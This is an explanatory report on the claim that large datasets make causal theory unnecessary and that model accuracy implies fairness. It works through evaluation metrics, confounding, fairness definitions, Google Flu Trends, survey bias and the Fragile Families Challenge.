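# The theory-free argument for machine learning and its use to justify the fairness of systems

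## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The theory-free argument for machine learning is the claim that large datasets and flexible models make a causal theory of the subject unnecessary. In machine learning, a program fits a mathematical function to past examples and then applies it to new cases. A bank can fit a function to old loans to predict who will repay, and a hospital can fit one to past patients' records to predict who will fall ill. On the theory-free view, neither needs an account of why people default or fall ill. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, use "theory" broadly to cover any prior commitment about the thing under study, which would include what causes what, what the categories mean and how the data arose.

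The argument began as a view about science, but people also use it to defend decisions about individuals. If a model starts from no theory, the thought goes, it starts from no prejudice either, and a high accuracy score then shows that its decisions are fair. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

1. With enough data and a flexible enough model, one can predict accurately without a causal theory.
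2. A model without theory carries no human prejudice.
3. High accuracy shows that the model has found what is true.
4. Decisions that rest on truth and carry no prejudice are fair.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few people would accept all four lines. Andrews and colleagues say the same of their account of the "theory-free ideal". They find the ideal mostly in turns of phrase, such as letting the data speak for themselves, and rarely in explicit argument. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) collects some bolder statements, including Chris Anderson's 2008 essay on the end of theory, but grants that the average scientist would probably deny that machine learning will soon make theory or expertise unnecessary.

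Single steps of the argument are easier to find. Developers of systems that judge people often advertise accuracy and fairness together. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems that use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, and examined eight closely. The lending company Upstart, for example, called its model significantly more accurate than traditional lending models and promised that future versions "will continue to be fair". But making both claims on the same page is not the same as inferring fairness from accuracy.

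In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) writes that people frequently use the "theory-free" argument, together with high scores, as "a misleading justification for the alleged fairness of a system", and that the argument also makes biases harder to detect. He objects mainly to steps 1 and 2. A deep neural network is still a model, even if nobody can easily read it, and people's values influence which datasets and variables they choose. Deleting race or sex from the inputs usually fails to remove bias, because the network can infer the missing trait from the remaining data. It is less clear how often people argue from accuracy to fairness in this way. Sublime gives no count, and the two works he cites when he introduces the theory-free view are both by its critics. The reconstructed argument is still worth testing, since each step has some plausibility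 and a person can rely on one without stating the rest.

Step 2 is appealing partly because the word "bias" is ambiguous. In ordinary speech, a biased decision is a discriminatory one. In machine learning, as Andrews and colleagues point out, the word is often short for inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a method to prefer some patterns to others that fit the data equally well. Mathematical results known as the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method can learn without such assumptions, so a model free of bias in the technical sense would be useless.

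The assumptions need not amount to a theory of lending or of disease. For example, the assumption that similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes is not specific to loans. In *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini defend roughly this position for science. They argue that building models is mostly indifferent to the theory of the field, although the finished model remains theory-laden in a weak sense. Step 1 is most defensible in this modest form.

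### How people train and score a model

Most of the systems in dispute come from supervised learning. The developer starts with past cases, each with a set of features (age, income, test results) and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. Training is a search for the function that makes the smallest average error on those cases. In the notation of Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook of machine learning, the quantity to minimise for a function *f* over *n* cases is

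(1/*n*) × Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ stands for the features of case *i*, *y*ᵢ for its label, and the loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistake.

A flexible function can do well on this measure by memorising its examples. Developers therefore keep some cases back and test the trained model on them, and the share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. The held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so high accuracy shows that the model works on new cases from that source, not that it will work elsewhere. Medical statisticians call this kind of test internal validation and distinguish it from external validation, which tests the model on people from another place, period or setting.

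This procedure doesn't require anyone to ask why the outcome occurs, and such prediction has a long record of success. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used counts of births and deaths in the city of Breslau to work out how the price of a life annuity should vary with the buyer's age, without a theory of why people die when they do. Hardt and Recht conclude that "prediction requires no physics".

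Predictive accuracy can be measured in several ways. The table below sorts 1,000 hypothetical people by whether they have some outcome, such as a disease or a later arrest, and whether a model flags them as likely to have it. The base rate, the share who have the outcome, is 10%.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) | 160 |
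| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives, FN) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four common measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 880/1,000 = 88%.
- Recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 70/100 = 70%.
- False positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 90/900 = 10%.
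- Precision, the share of flagged people who really have the outcome: TP / (TP + FP) = 70/160, or about 44%.

A rule that flags nobody would be wrong about the 100 people who have the outcome and right about the other 900. Its accuracy would be 90%, two points higher than the model's, even though it would identify none of the people who have the outcome. When an outcome is rare, high accuracy may reflect little more than that rarity.

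Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If recall stays at 70% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only 10 people in 1,000 have the outcome, the model flags 7 of those 10 along with 99 of the other 990, and precision falls from 44% to under 7%. Sublime complains that published work prioritizes accuracy, then recall, and neglects precision and the treatment of people without the outcome. Those last two measures matter most to people whom a system may wrongly accuse.

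Many models give each person a risk score instead of a yes or no, and two more measures apply to these scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs in the table, so a model that ranked 76,500 of them correctly would have an AUC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that among people given a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. If *R* is the score and *Y* = 1 marks the outcome, this means P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*) = *r* for every score *r*.

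A model can have either property without the other. One that gives all 1,000 people a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated here but has an AUC of 0.5. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use a real model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would ruin its calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the estimates would stay in the same order. The model would then advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

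They also warn that neither good ranking nor good calibration is enough to show that doctors should use a model, because neither measure accounts for how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the tumour model, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means that they accept up to nine needless major operations for each one on a real cancer. At that ratio, the 90 false positives in the table cancel 10 of the 70 true positives, leaving a net gain equivalent to 60 true positives. The rule that flags nobody is 90% accurate but has a net gain of zero. The warning bears directly on the theory-free argument because someone has to supply the ratio, and it comes from medical judgement, not from the test data.

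### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

Step 3 moves from accuracy to truth, and whether that move is sound depends on which truth a person needs. A trained model estimates P(outcome | features), which is how often people with these features have the outcome while everyone goes on acting as they do now. Someone making a decision often needs P(outcome | features, do(action)), which is how often those people would have the outcome if somebody took a particular action towards all of them. The "do" is notation from causal inference for making something happen, as opposed to observing that it happened.

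Hardt and Recht illustrate the difference with young drivers. Accident records can show whether 16-year-old drivers crash more often than 18-year-olds, but not, by themselves, whether raising the legal driving age by two years would save lives. The 18-year-olds may crash less only because they have driven for longer, and people who started driving at 18 would not have that experience.

Even perfect knowledge of the first quantity does not determine the second. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, with the same age, diagnosis and test results. Doctors currently give a drug to 500 of them, of whom 100 die, and withhold it from the other 500, of whom 50 die. A good model will correctly put each patient's risk of death at 15%, the average over current practice (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%).

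Suppose first that the doctors chose by tossing a coin. The two halves were then equally ill, so the drug doubles the death rate. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 would die if the doctors stopped using the drug, and 200 would die if they gave it to everyone.

Suppose instead that the doctors could see at the bedside that 500 of the patients were frail, gave the drug only to them, and wrote nothing down. Among the frail patients, 100 died, but 200 would have died without the drug. Among the sturdier patients, 50 died, but only 25 would have died with it. In this case, 250 patients would die if nobody got the drug and 125 if everybody did.

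Both stories produce the same records, and so the same model with the same held-out accuracy, but they call for opposite decisions. In the second story, frailty is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so creates a misleading correlation. Adding the drug to the model's features would, if anything, make things worse, because the model would correctly predict 20% deaths with the drug and 10% without, and a careless reader would conclude that the drug kills. A million more patients from the same hospital would not help either, because the doubt does not come from the sample size. This report uses the term "hidden causal error" for a mistake of this sort, which leaves held-out accuracy unchanged and does harm once the model guides decisions.

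A defender of step 1 could reply that researchers should collect different data. If they assigned the drug by coin toss, they would find 20% deaths against 10% in the first story and 12.5% against 25% in the second, with hardly any theory of how the drug works. This is a fair point, and much of medicine relies on such experiments. But someone must first recognise that the ordinary records are not enough, and an experiment is often impossible or unethical. Without one, as Hardt and Recht put it, causal conclusions depend on substantive judgements about the problem that data alone cannot verify.

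The harm does not necessarily show up later as a fall in the model's scores. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and it reserves radiotherapy for patients with the better predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it.

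In an invented example, 500 patients have slow tumours and 500 have fast ones. Of the patients with slow tumours, 350 survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 250 survive with treatment and 150 without it. The model has an AUC of about 0.60 while everyone receives treatment. Under the new policy, 100 more people die but the AUC rises to 0.70, which anyone monitoring only the AUC would report as an improvement. The AUC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups and more of the model's predictions of death are correct.

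The reverse can also happen. If doctors treat the patients whom a model flags for heart attacks, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the AUC may fall because the model did some good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. In that setting, whether a rise in AUC is good depends on the old policy and on whether the predicted outcome is desirable. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has changed nothing, and so was useless for making decisions.

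### Three meanings of fairness

Step 4 raises a different difficulty. Even if a model has found the truth, including the causes, whether decisions based on it are fair depends on what "fair" means, and people who argue about algorithms use the word in at least three ways.

The oldest of these is equal treatment of like cases. A computer program seems well suited to it because it gives identical records identical scores, but applying the principle requires deciding which similarities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the principle supports two rival demands on a score that predicts reoffending, either that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Sometimes fairness even seems to require ignoring differences, as when airport staff screen everyone's bags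 although some travellers pose more risk than others.

Hardt and Recht offer a case that grants the defender of step 4 perfect prediction. A firm knows exactly how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years, and it hires everyone above a certain number. This rule works against people who are likely to take the parental leave that the firm offers, and many would say that taking leave should not count against an applicant. Whether two applicants who differ only in whether they will take leave are "like cases" is a moral question, and predicting hours more accurately would not help answer it.

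A second meaning is equality of error rates between groups. For the false positive rate, with *G* for the group, *Ŷ* = 1 for a flag and *Y* = 0 for a person without the outcome, the requirement is

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*).

Equal accuracy does not guarantee this. The 1,000 people in the table could be split into two groups of 500, each with 50 people who have the outcome. Suppose the model makes 60 mistakes in each group. In the first, all 60 are false positives, while in the second, 30 are false positives and 30 are missed cases. Accuracy is 88% in both groups, but someone without the outcome is twice as likely to be flagged in the first group (60 in 450) as in the second (30 in 450). When base rates also differ between groups, equal error rates generally conflict with other reasonable requirements. This conflict came to light in the dispute over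 COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States.

Fairness can also mean that a protected attribute has no wrongful causal influence on a decision. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids or limits unequal treatment. Judging fairness in this sense requires knowing why a person got the decision, which rates alone do not show. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and about 35% of the women. Yet four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and one of those four admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

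The original study concluded that the admissions committees had on the whole been fair. Hardt and Recht are more cautious, because the records do not show how well qualified the applicants were or why women avoided certain departments, which may have had a reputation for treating them badly. If the women who applied to male-dominated departments were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there could be a sign of discrimination. Even asking clearly whether there was discrimination requires a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which. Calling discrimination "wrongful" then requires a moral judgement about each causal path from sex to admission.

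Some complaints fit none of these meanings because they involve no comparison between people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) asks readers to imagine COMPAS without any racial disparity. One could still object to locking people up for crimes they have not yet committed, or to a score that a defendant cannot understand or challenge. This is a reason not to expect too much of fairness measures, but it does not support step 4. For that step to hold, accuracy would have to resolve these objections too.

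The cases that follow concern different steps of the argument. Forecasts of flu and of children's life outcomes test step 1. So does AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and is perhaps the best evidence for that step. Parole and bail raise the question of whether an accurate prediction is sometimes enough for a decision. A model of pneumonia risk and a hospital algorithm that accurately predicted the wrong thing both test step 3. Attempts to read criminality from faces test steps 2 and 3 together. The COMPAS dispute and the proposal known as counterfactual fairness concern step 4, as do insurance and hiring, where, under the rules, a good prediction is sometimes sufficient justification.

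## Origins of the claim and its first tests in flu and life-outcome forecasts

Step 1 of the argument, that one can predict accurately without a causal theory, comes from a dispute among statisticians over how to judge a model. Leo Breiman joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980 after thirteen years as a freelance consultant, and found that the research in the journals had little to do with the problems his clients had paid him to solve. In *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001), he divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produces the data, such as a straight-line relationship plus random noise, then estimate its constants and draw conclusions from them. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well.

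Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions describe the formula, so they may be wrong if the formula imitates nature poorly. One of his examples was a study of whether a university discriminated against women in setting salaries. The researcher fitted a straight-line formula with 25 measures of academic performance and a variable for gender. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman thought they should first have asked whether the data could answer the question and whether such a formula was suitable. Standard tests of fit gave little protection against an unsuitable formula. When he simulated data in seven dimensions, they did not reject a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved.

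Breiman proposed judging models by their accuracy on cases not used to fit them. He also believed that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the underlying process. Neither claim makes theory unnecessary, and he wrote that he was "not against data models per se". His best example of success depended on chemistry. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which the molecule breaks, to determine whether the compound contained chlorine. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure. Two standard methods were hard to adapt to spectra of varying length, so he looked up the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A decision tree, which sorts cases by asking such questions in sequence, then correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine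 and 95% of those without.

Breiman also observed that models can predict almost equally well but imply different things about which variables matter, which counts against step 3, the move from accuracy to truth. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30 variables, and many of those sets usually predict the outcome almost equally well. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. At most one of 32 conflicting accounts can be right, and an analyst cannot identify it from the test error.

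In a reply printed with the paper, David Cox, who had invented one of the formulas that Breiman thought medical researchers overused, accepted that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, for example in short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood warnings. But people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how many Americans would get cancer if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought that answers to such questions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage in his rejoinder and added, "I agree," so even the leading advocate of prediction did not hold the theory-free view about the effects of interventions.

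Breiman conceded less to Bradley Efron, who objected that prediction alone is only occasionally sufficient. Efron noted that the post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes. Breiman replied that the more accurate a model is, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important. This is reasonable advice against trusting a model that predicts badly, but it fails as a general rule about causes, as the case of the frail patients and the life-saving drug showed.

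A third commentator, Bruce Hoadley, worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac and largely agreed with Breiman. He said that since the 1960s the company's engineers had chosen whatever formula did best on a test sample, never claiming that it was correct. He warned from experience that a test sample usually comes from the current population, and "things do change". Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months for this reason.

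### From a standard for models to the end of theory

Breiman had wanted statisticians to test their models differently, but Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory" and proposed that scientists could stop building models. He argued that massive data was making the old procedure of forming a hypothesis, building a model and testing it obsolete. *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data* quotes a passage in which he dismisses every theory of human behaviour, "from linguistics to sociology". Anderson wrote that it does not matter why people do what they do, because we can track and measure what they do, and "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves".

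Anderson said that scientists distrust correlations because a correlation could be a coincidence. *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, identified this as his main error. Enough data can rule out coincidence, but not a confounder such as frailty in the drug example. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, it may be only because people in poor health dislike spinach.

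The *Wired* essay also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, in support of its claim: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called this a silly statement that he had never made and did not believe. He had made a milder point to the magazine's fact-checkers, that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, one may as well see whether a computer can learn it quickly from data. He also reported that when he asked Anderson about the essay, Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction." It is therefore doubtful that Anderson himself believed the essay's claim, which is the boldest version of step 1.

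Norvig himself thought that people always use data with some theory in mind. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses, anyone who forecasts that it will land heads about half the time assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on coins. Someone who builds a spelling corrector from data assumes, among other things, that people make small slips more often than large ones. Norvig also retold a story about two pioneers of artificial intelligence that bears on step 2. The young Gerald Sussman explains that he has wired a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play noughts and crosses. Marvin Minsky shuts his eyes, "so that the room will be empty". Norvig concluded that the network does have preconceptions, but its builder doesn't know what they are.

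*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009), which Norvig wrote with two Google colleagues, makes a narrower case than Anderson's essay, though it is sometimes read as a companion to it. The article concerns tasks that involve human beings, above all language processing. No concise formula like those of physics covers such tasks. Halevy and colleagues noted that an informal and still incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They advised accepting the complexity and building models from the large, untidy records that people leave when they write, speak and translate.

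Step 1 is most persuasive for machine translation, for reasons that do not apply to every subject. People who translate documents produce examples of exactly what the model is supposed to produce. The developer also does not need to know what would happen if someone changed the world, because the program only has to do what human translators already do. Forecasting an epidemic from what people type into a search engine is different, because the searches are only a proxy for illness.

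### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, five months after Anderson's essay, Google launched a service that used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. Its estimates were about a day old. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures, based on doctors' reports of the share of visits that were for flu-like illness, after a delay of one to two weeks.

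Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described how Google and CDC researchers had built the model, with an automated method "requiring no prior knowledge about influenza". They counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week and state by state, between 2003 and 2008. For each search they asked how well its frequency alone would reproduce the CDC's figures in nine regions of the country, which meant fitting 450 million small models. They ranked the searches by the results and added them together from the top of the list until the fit to held-out weeks stopped improving. This left 45 searches. The final formula had a single input:

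logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*) + ε,

where *P* is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of all searches that are among the chosen 45, and ε is the error. The logit of a share *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and β₀ and β₁ are constants that the researchers estimated from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions).

The model did very well by the standard Breiman recommended. Its estimates had an average correlation with the CDC's figures of 0.90 in the weeks used to fit it, and 0.97 in 42 later weeks that the researchers had not used in any earlier step.

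The researchers still used some knowledge of flu to check the method. All 45 selected searches concerned flu, its symptoms, its complications, or related diseases and remedies. The researchers found this reassuring, because they would have taken seemingly unrelated searches as evidence that the method was invalid. But 19 of the next 55 searches had nothing to do with illness, including some about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season. The fit dropped steeply when the researchers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points to match, some searches were bound to rise and fall with flu by chance or because both are seasonal.

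The model ran into its first serious trouble within months, when a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States in spring 2009 and caused a pandemic outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and the CDC, found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 during the first wave, from March to August. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, had made up 42% of the model's search volume, and people now made fewer of them than the earlier relationship between searches and flu implied. The season may have mattered too, since people who fall ill in summer may search for different things.

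The correlation over the whole pandemic, from March to December, could easily have hidden this. It was still 0.91, because the model's estimates rose and fell with the large autumn wave. But the typical size of the model's errors had tripled, because it greatly underestimated the amount of illness. Correlation, like the AUC, does not measure whether estimates are the right size. Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the first wave, replacing the original searches with about 160 new ones. Nearly three-quarters of the new searches contained the word "flu". Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 for the new model in the first wave, but Google had used data from those weeks to build it.

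The new model then erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. It overshot the true level by more than half in the winter of 2011–12, and at one point the following winter its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) report in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* that it also placed the peak of that second winter three weeks late. Flu was above its seasonal baseline in 29 weeks between 2010 and 2013, and Google's estimate was within 10% of the CDC's figure in two of them.

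Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of these errors than the alarming news coverage that many people blamed. In June 2011 Google began to suggest further searches related to the one a person had made, and by February 2012 it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes would lead more people to search for flu treatments, or for how to tell flu from a cold, even if no more of them were ill. Searches of these kinds did rise and fall with the model's errors, though the evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the list of searches in its model. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu in the winter of 2012–13, and Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this kind of false alert. But coverage in one winter cannot explain errors that lasted two years, and the 2009 model had held up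 through earlier scares.

If this explanation is right, more search data of the same kind would not have helped. The model depended on a stable relationship between being ill and typing certain words, and Google's engineers were changing that relationship for commercial reasons. To anticipate the problem, someone would have had to think about how the data arose, which is part of theory in the broad sense used here.

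The methods that beat Google's model were even simpler, though, so the episode was not a victory for theories of epidemics. A projection from the CDC's old figures, adjusted for the time of year, missed the true share of doctor visits by 0.31 percentage points on average, against 0.49 for Google's model. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) showed that just repeating the most recent week's figure also forecast better than Google's model. That rule contains no biology, but it works because flu changes slowly from week to week and because each new figure corrects the forecast. A published reply, *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argued that this ability to correct course should not be confused with simplicity, and that models built on big data still have a role in forecasting.

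Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, observed that most earlier critics had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which nobody had when Google published its estimates. Officials had to act on preliminary figures, which also contained errors. Excluding the winter of 2012–13, the average squared error of Google's estimates was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures. In that winter, it was more than 30 times as large.

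Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, a method championed by Breiman that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were Google's recent estimates and the CDC's recent figures. The correction cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the bad winter, leaving it lower than the error in the preliminary CDC figures. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts for one to four weeks ahead improved the forecasts in every season and in all but two regions. The correction came too late for Google's service, which had stopped publishing estimates in 2015. The result supports a modest version of step 1, in which search data are useful as long as somebody keeps checking them against doctors' reports.

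### Why size does not cure a biased sample

Anderson's phrase "with enough data" suggests that a dataset's size can make up for its faults. *Big Data and the Little Big Bang* recounts that five years after his essay, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued that access to whole datasets was making sampling obsolete. Sampling is unnecessary when a dataset includes everyone, but most large datasets include only the people who happened to use a service, visit a hospital or answer a question. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much size helps in these incomplete datasets.

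Suppose that someone wants to know an average in a population, such as the share of voters who support a candidate, and has answers from a fraction *f* of the population. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population, and let ρ be the correlation, across everyone in it, between being in the sample and the answer a person would give. The error of the sample average is then exactly

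error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

In a random sample ρ differs from zero only by chance, and it shrinks as the population grows. If people with one answer are less willing to respond, ρ does not shrink, and taking a larger number of people from a larger population at the same rate leaves the error where it was. To see what such a sample is worth, one can ask how many randomly chosen people would give an equally large error. The average squared error of a random sample of *n* people is about σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the square of the expression above gives the effective sample size:

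*n* ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ².

In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. Survey data suggested that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. If 1% of eligible voters had answered, about 2.3 million people, then *f*/(1 − *f*) would be about 0.0101 and 1/ρ² would be 40,000. The effective sample size is their product, about 400, so the estimate would be about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400 people, 99.98% fewer than the number who answered.

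A correlation as small as 0.005 can reflect a noticeable difference in behaviour. If half of all voters support Trump, it arises when 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of other voters answer. *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a retelling of the example on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the gap as a tenth of a percentage point. Because the response rates are so low, however, this gap makes his supporters almost 10% less likely to answer than other voters. They then make up 47.5% of the sample instead of 50%, an error of 2.5 points. The usual formula for the margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would give less than 0.07 points for a sample of this size. Meng writes that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", because a pollster who trusts this formula becomes more confident of a wrong answer as the sample grows.

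Held-out data would not expose the error either. If the pollster set aside a tenth of the 2.3 million answers as a test, about 47.5% of those would also support Trump, because the same people were missing from both parts. Matching the sample to the population by age, sex and race may not help, since the sample in the example may already be demographically representative.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University researchers ran one through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau ran another, with about 75,000 responses per round. The polling firm Ipsos, working with the news outlet Axios, questioned only about 1,000 people at a time but recruited its panel more carefully.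 By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 14, judged by the CDC's later count of doses. The Ipsos survey was close to the CDC's figure. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been.

Meng's identity concerns averages, and a model that predicts individuals may still work when trained on a skewed sample. If young people are scarce in the data but those included resemble those who are missing, a flexible model that uses age as an input can still predict well for the young. This requires the missing people to resemble those present once the model has taken its inputs into account. The sample contains no evidence about the missing people, so someone has to judge why they are missing, and that judgment again depends on an account of how the data arose.

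### The Fragile Families Challenge

Flu Trends and the surveys had flaws in their data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest to test how well flexible models do when social scientists have collected the data carefully and for research. The contest used the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and again at about ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had just collected data at age 15 and had not yet released it, so nobody outside the study could know the outcomes that contestants had to predict.

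The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age 9. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance (or "grit"), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or had joined job training. Entrants saw the outcomes for half the families and tried to predict the rest. The organisers scored the final entries on families whose outcomes they had kept secret throughout. The 160 teams that submitted valid entries could use any method, and many used machine learning.

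The score was *R*² on the held-out families,

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²,

where *y*ᵢ is the true outcome for family *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ the prediction, and *ȳ* the average outcome among the training families. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than giving every family the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and only about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, even these figures flatter the models. At 0.2 the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if one had predicted the average for everybody (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), and at 0.05 it is about 3% smaller.

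The organisers also built a simple benchmark, a standard regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself at age 9, or a closely related measure. The best entries, which could draw on thousands of variables, beat this benchmark only slightly. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and different methods tended to predict poorly for the same families.

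This result is stronger evidence against the theory-free argument than the failure of Flu Trends, because nobody had changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes partway through. It counts against theory almost as much. Social scientists have studied these families for years and could enter the contest, yet no team used an understanding of poverty or schooling to predict much better than the others. The contest most clearly undermines the belief that flexible models will find strong patterns in any rich dataset about people's lives, which gives anyone who sells such predictions to a school or a welfare office less reason to be confident in them.

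The strongest objection is that four thousand families may not be "enough data". That is a tiny sample for methods that work best with millions of examples, especially with three times as many variables as families, and it may have been too small to reveal patterns that exist. Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families at length. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues separated the error that a larger sample could remove from the error that would remain even if a model made the best possible use of its inputs. A larger sample would still have missed some of what shaped the children's lives, either because it happened after age 9, when the inputs ended, or because the survey never asked about it.

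Researchers can test the objection with population registers, in which some governments record the jobs, incomes, addresses and medical visits of everyone in the country. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) used Danish registers that cover about six million people. They wrote each life as a sequence of events, much as a sentence is a sequence of words, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years more accurately than life tables and several other kinds of model. This is a success for step 1, but death differs from school grades or eviction in that age, sex and existing illness already predict it fairly well, and a medical register records much of what matters. The study shows that scale helps with one outcome, but leaves open whether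 it would help with the outcomes on which the Fragile Families teams did worst.

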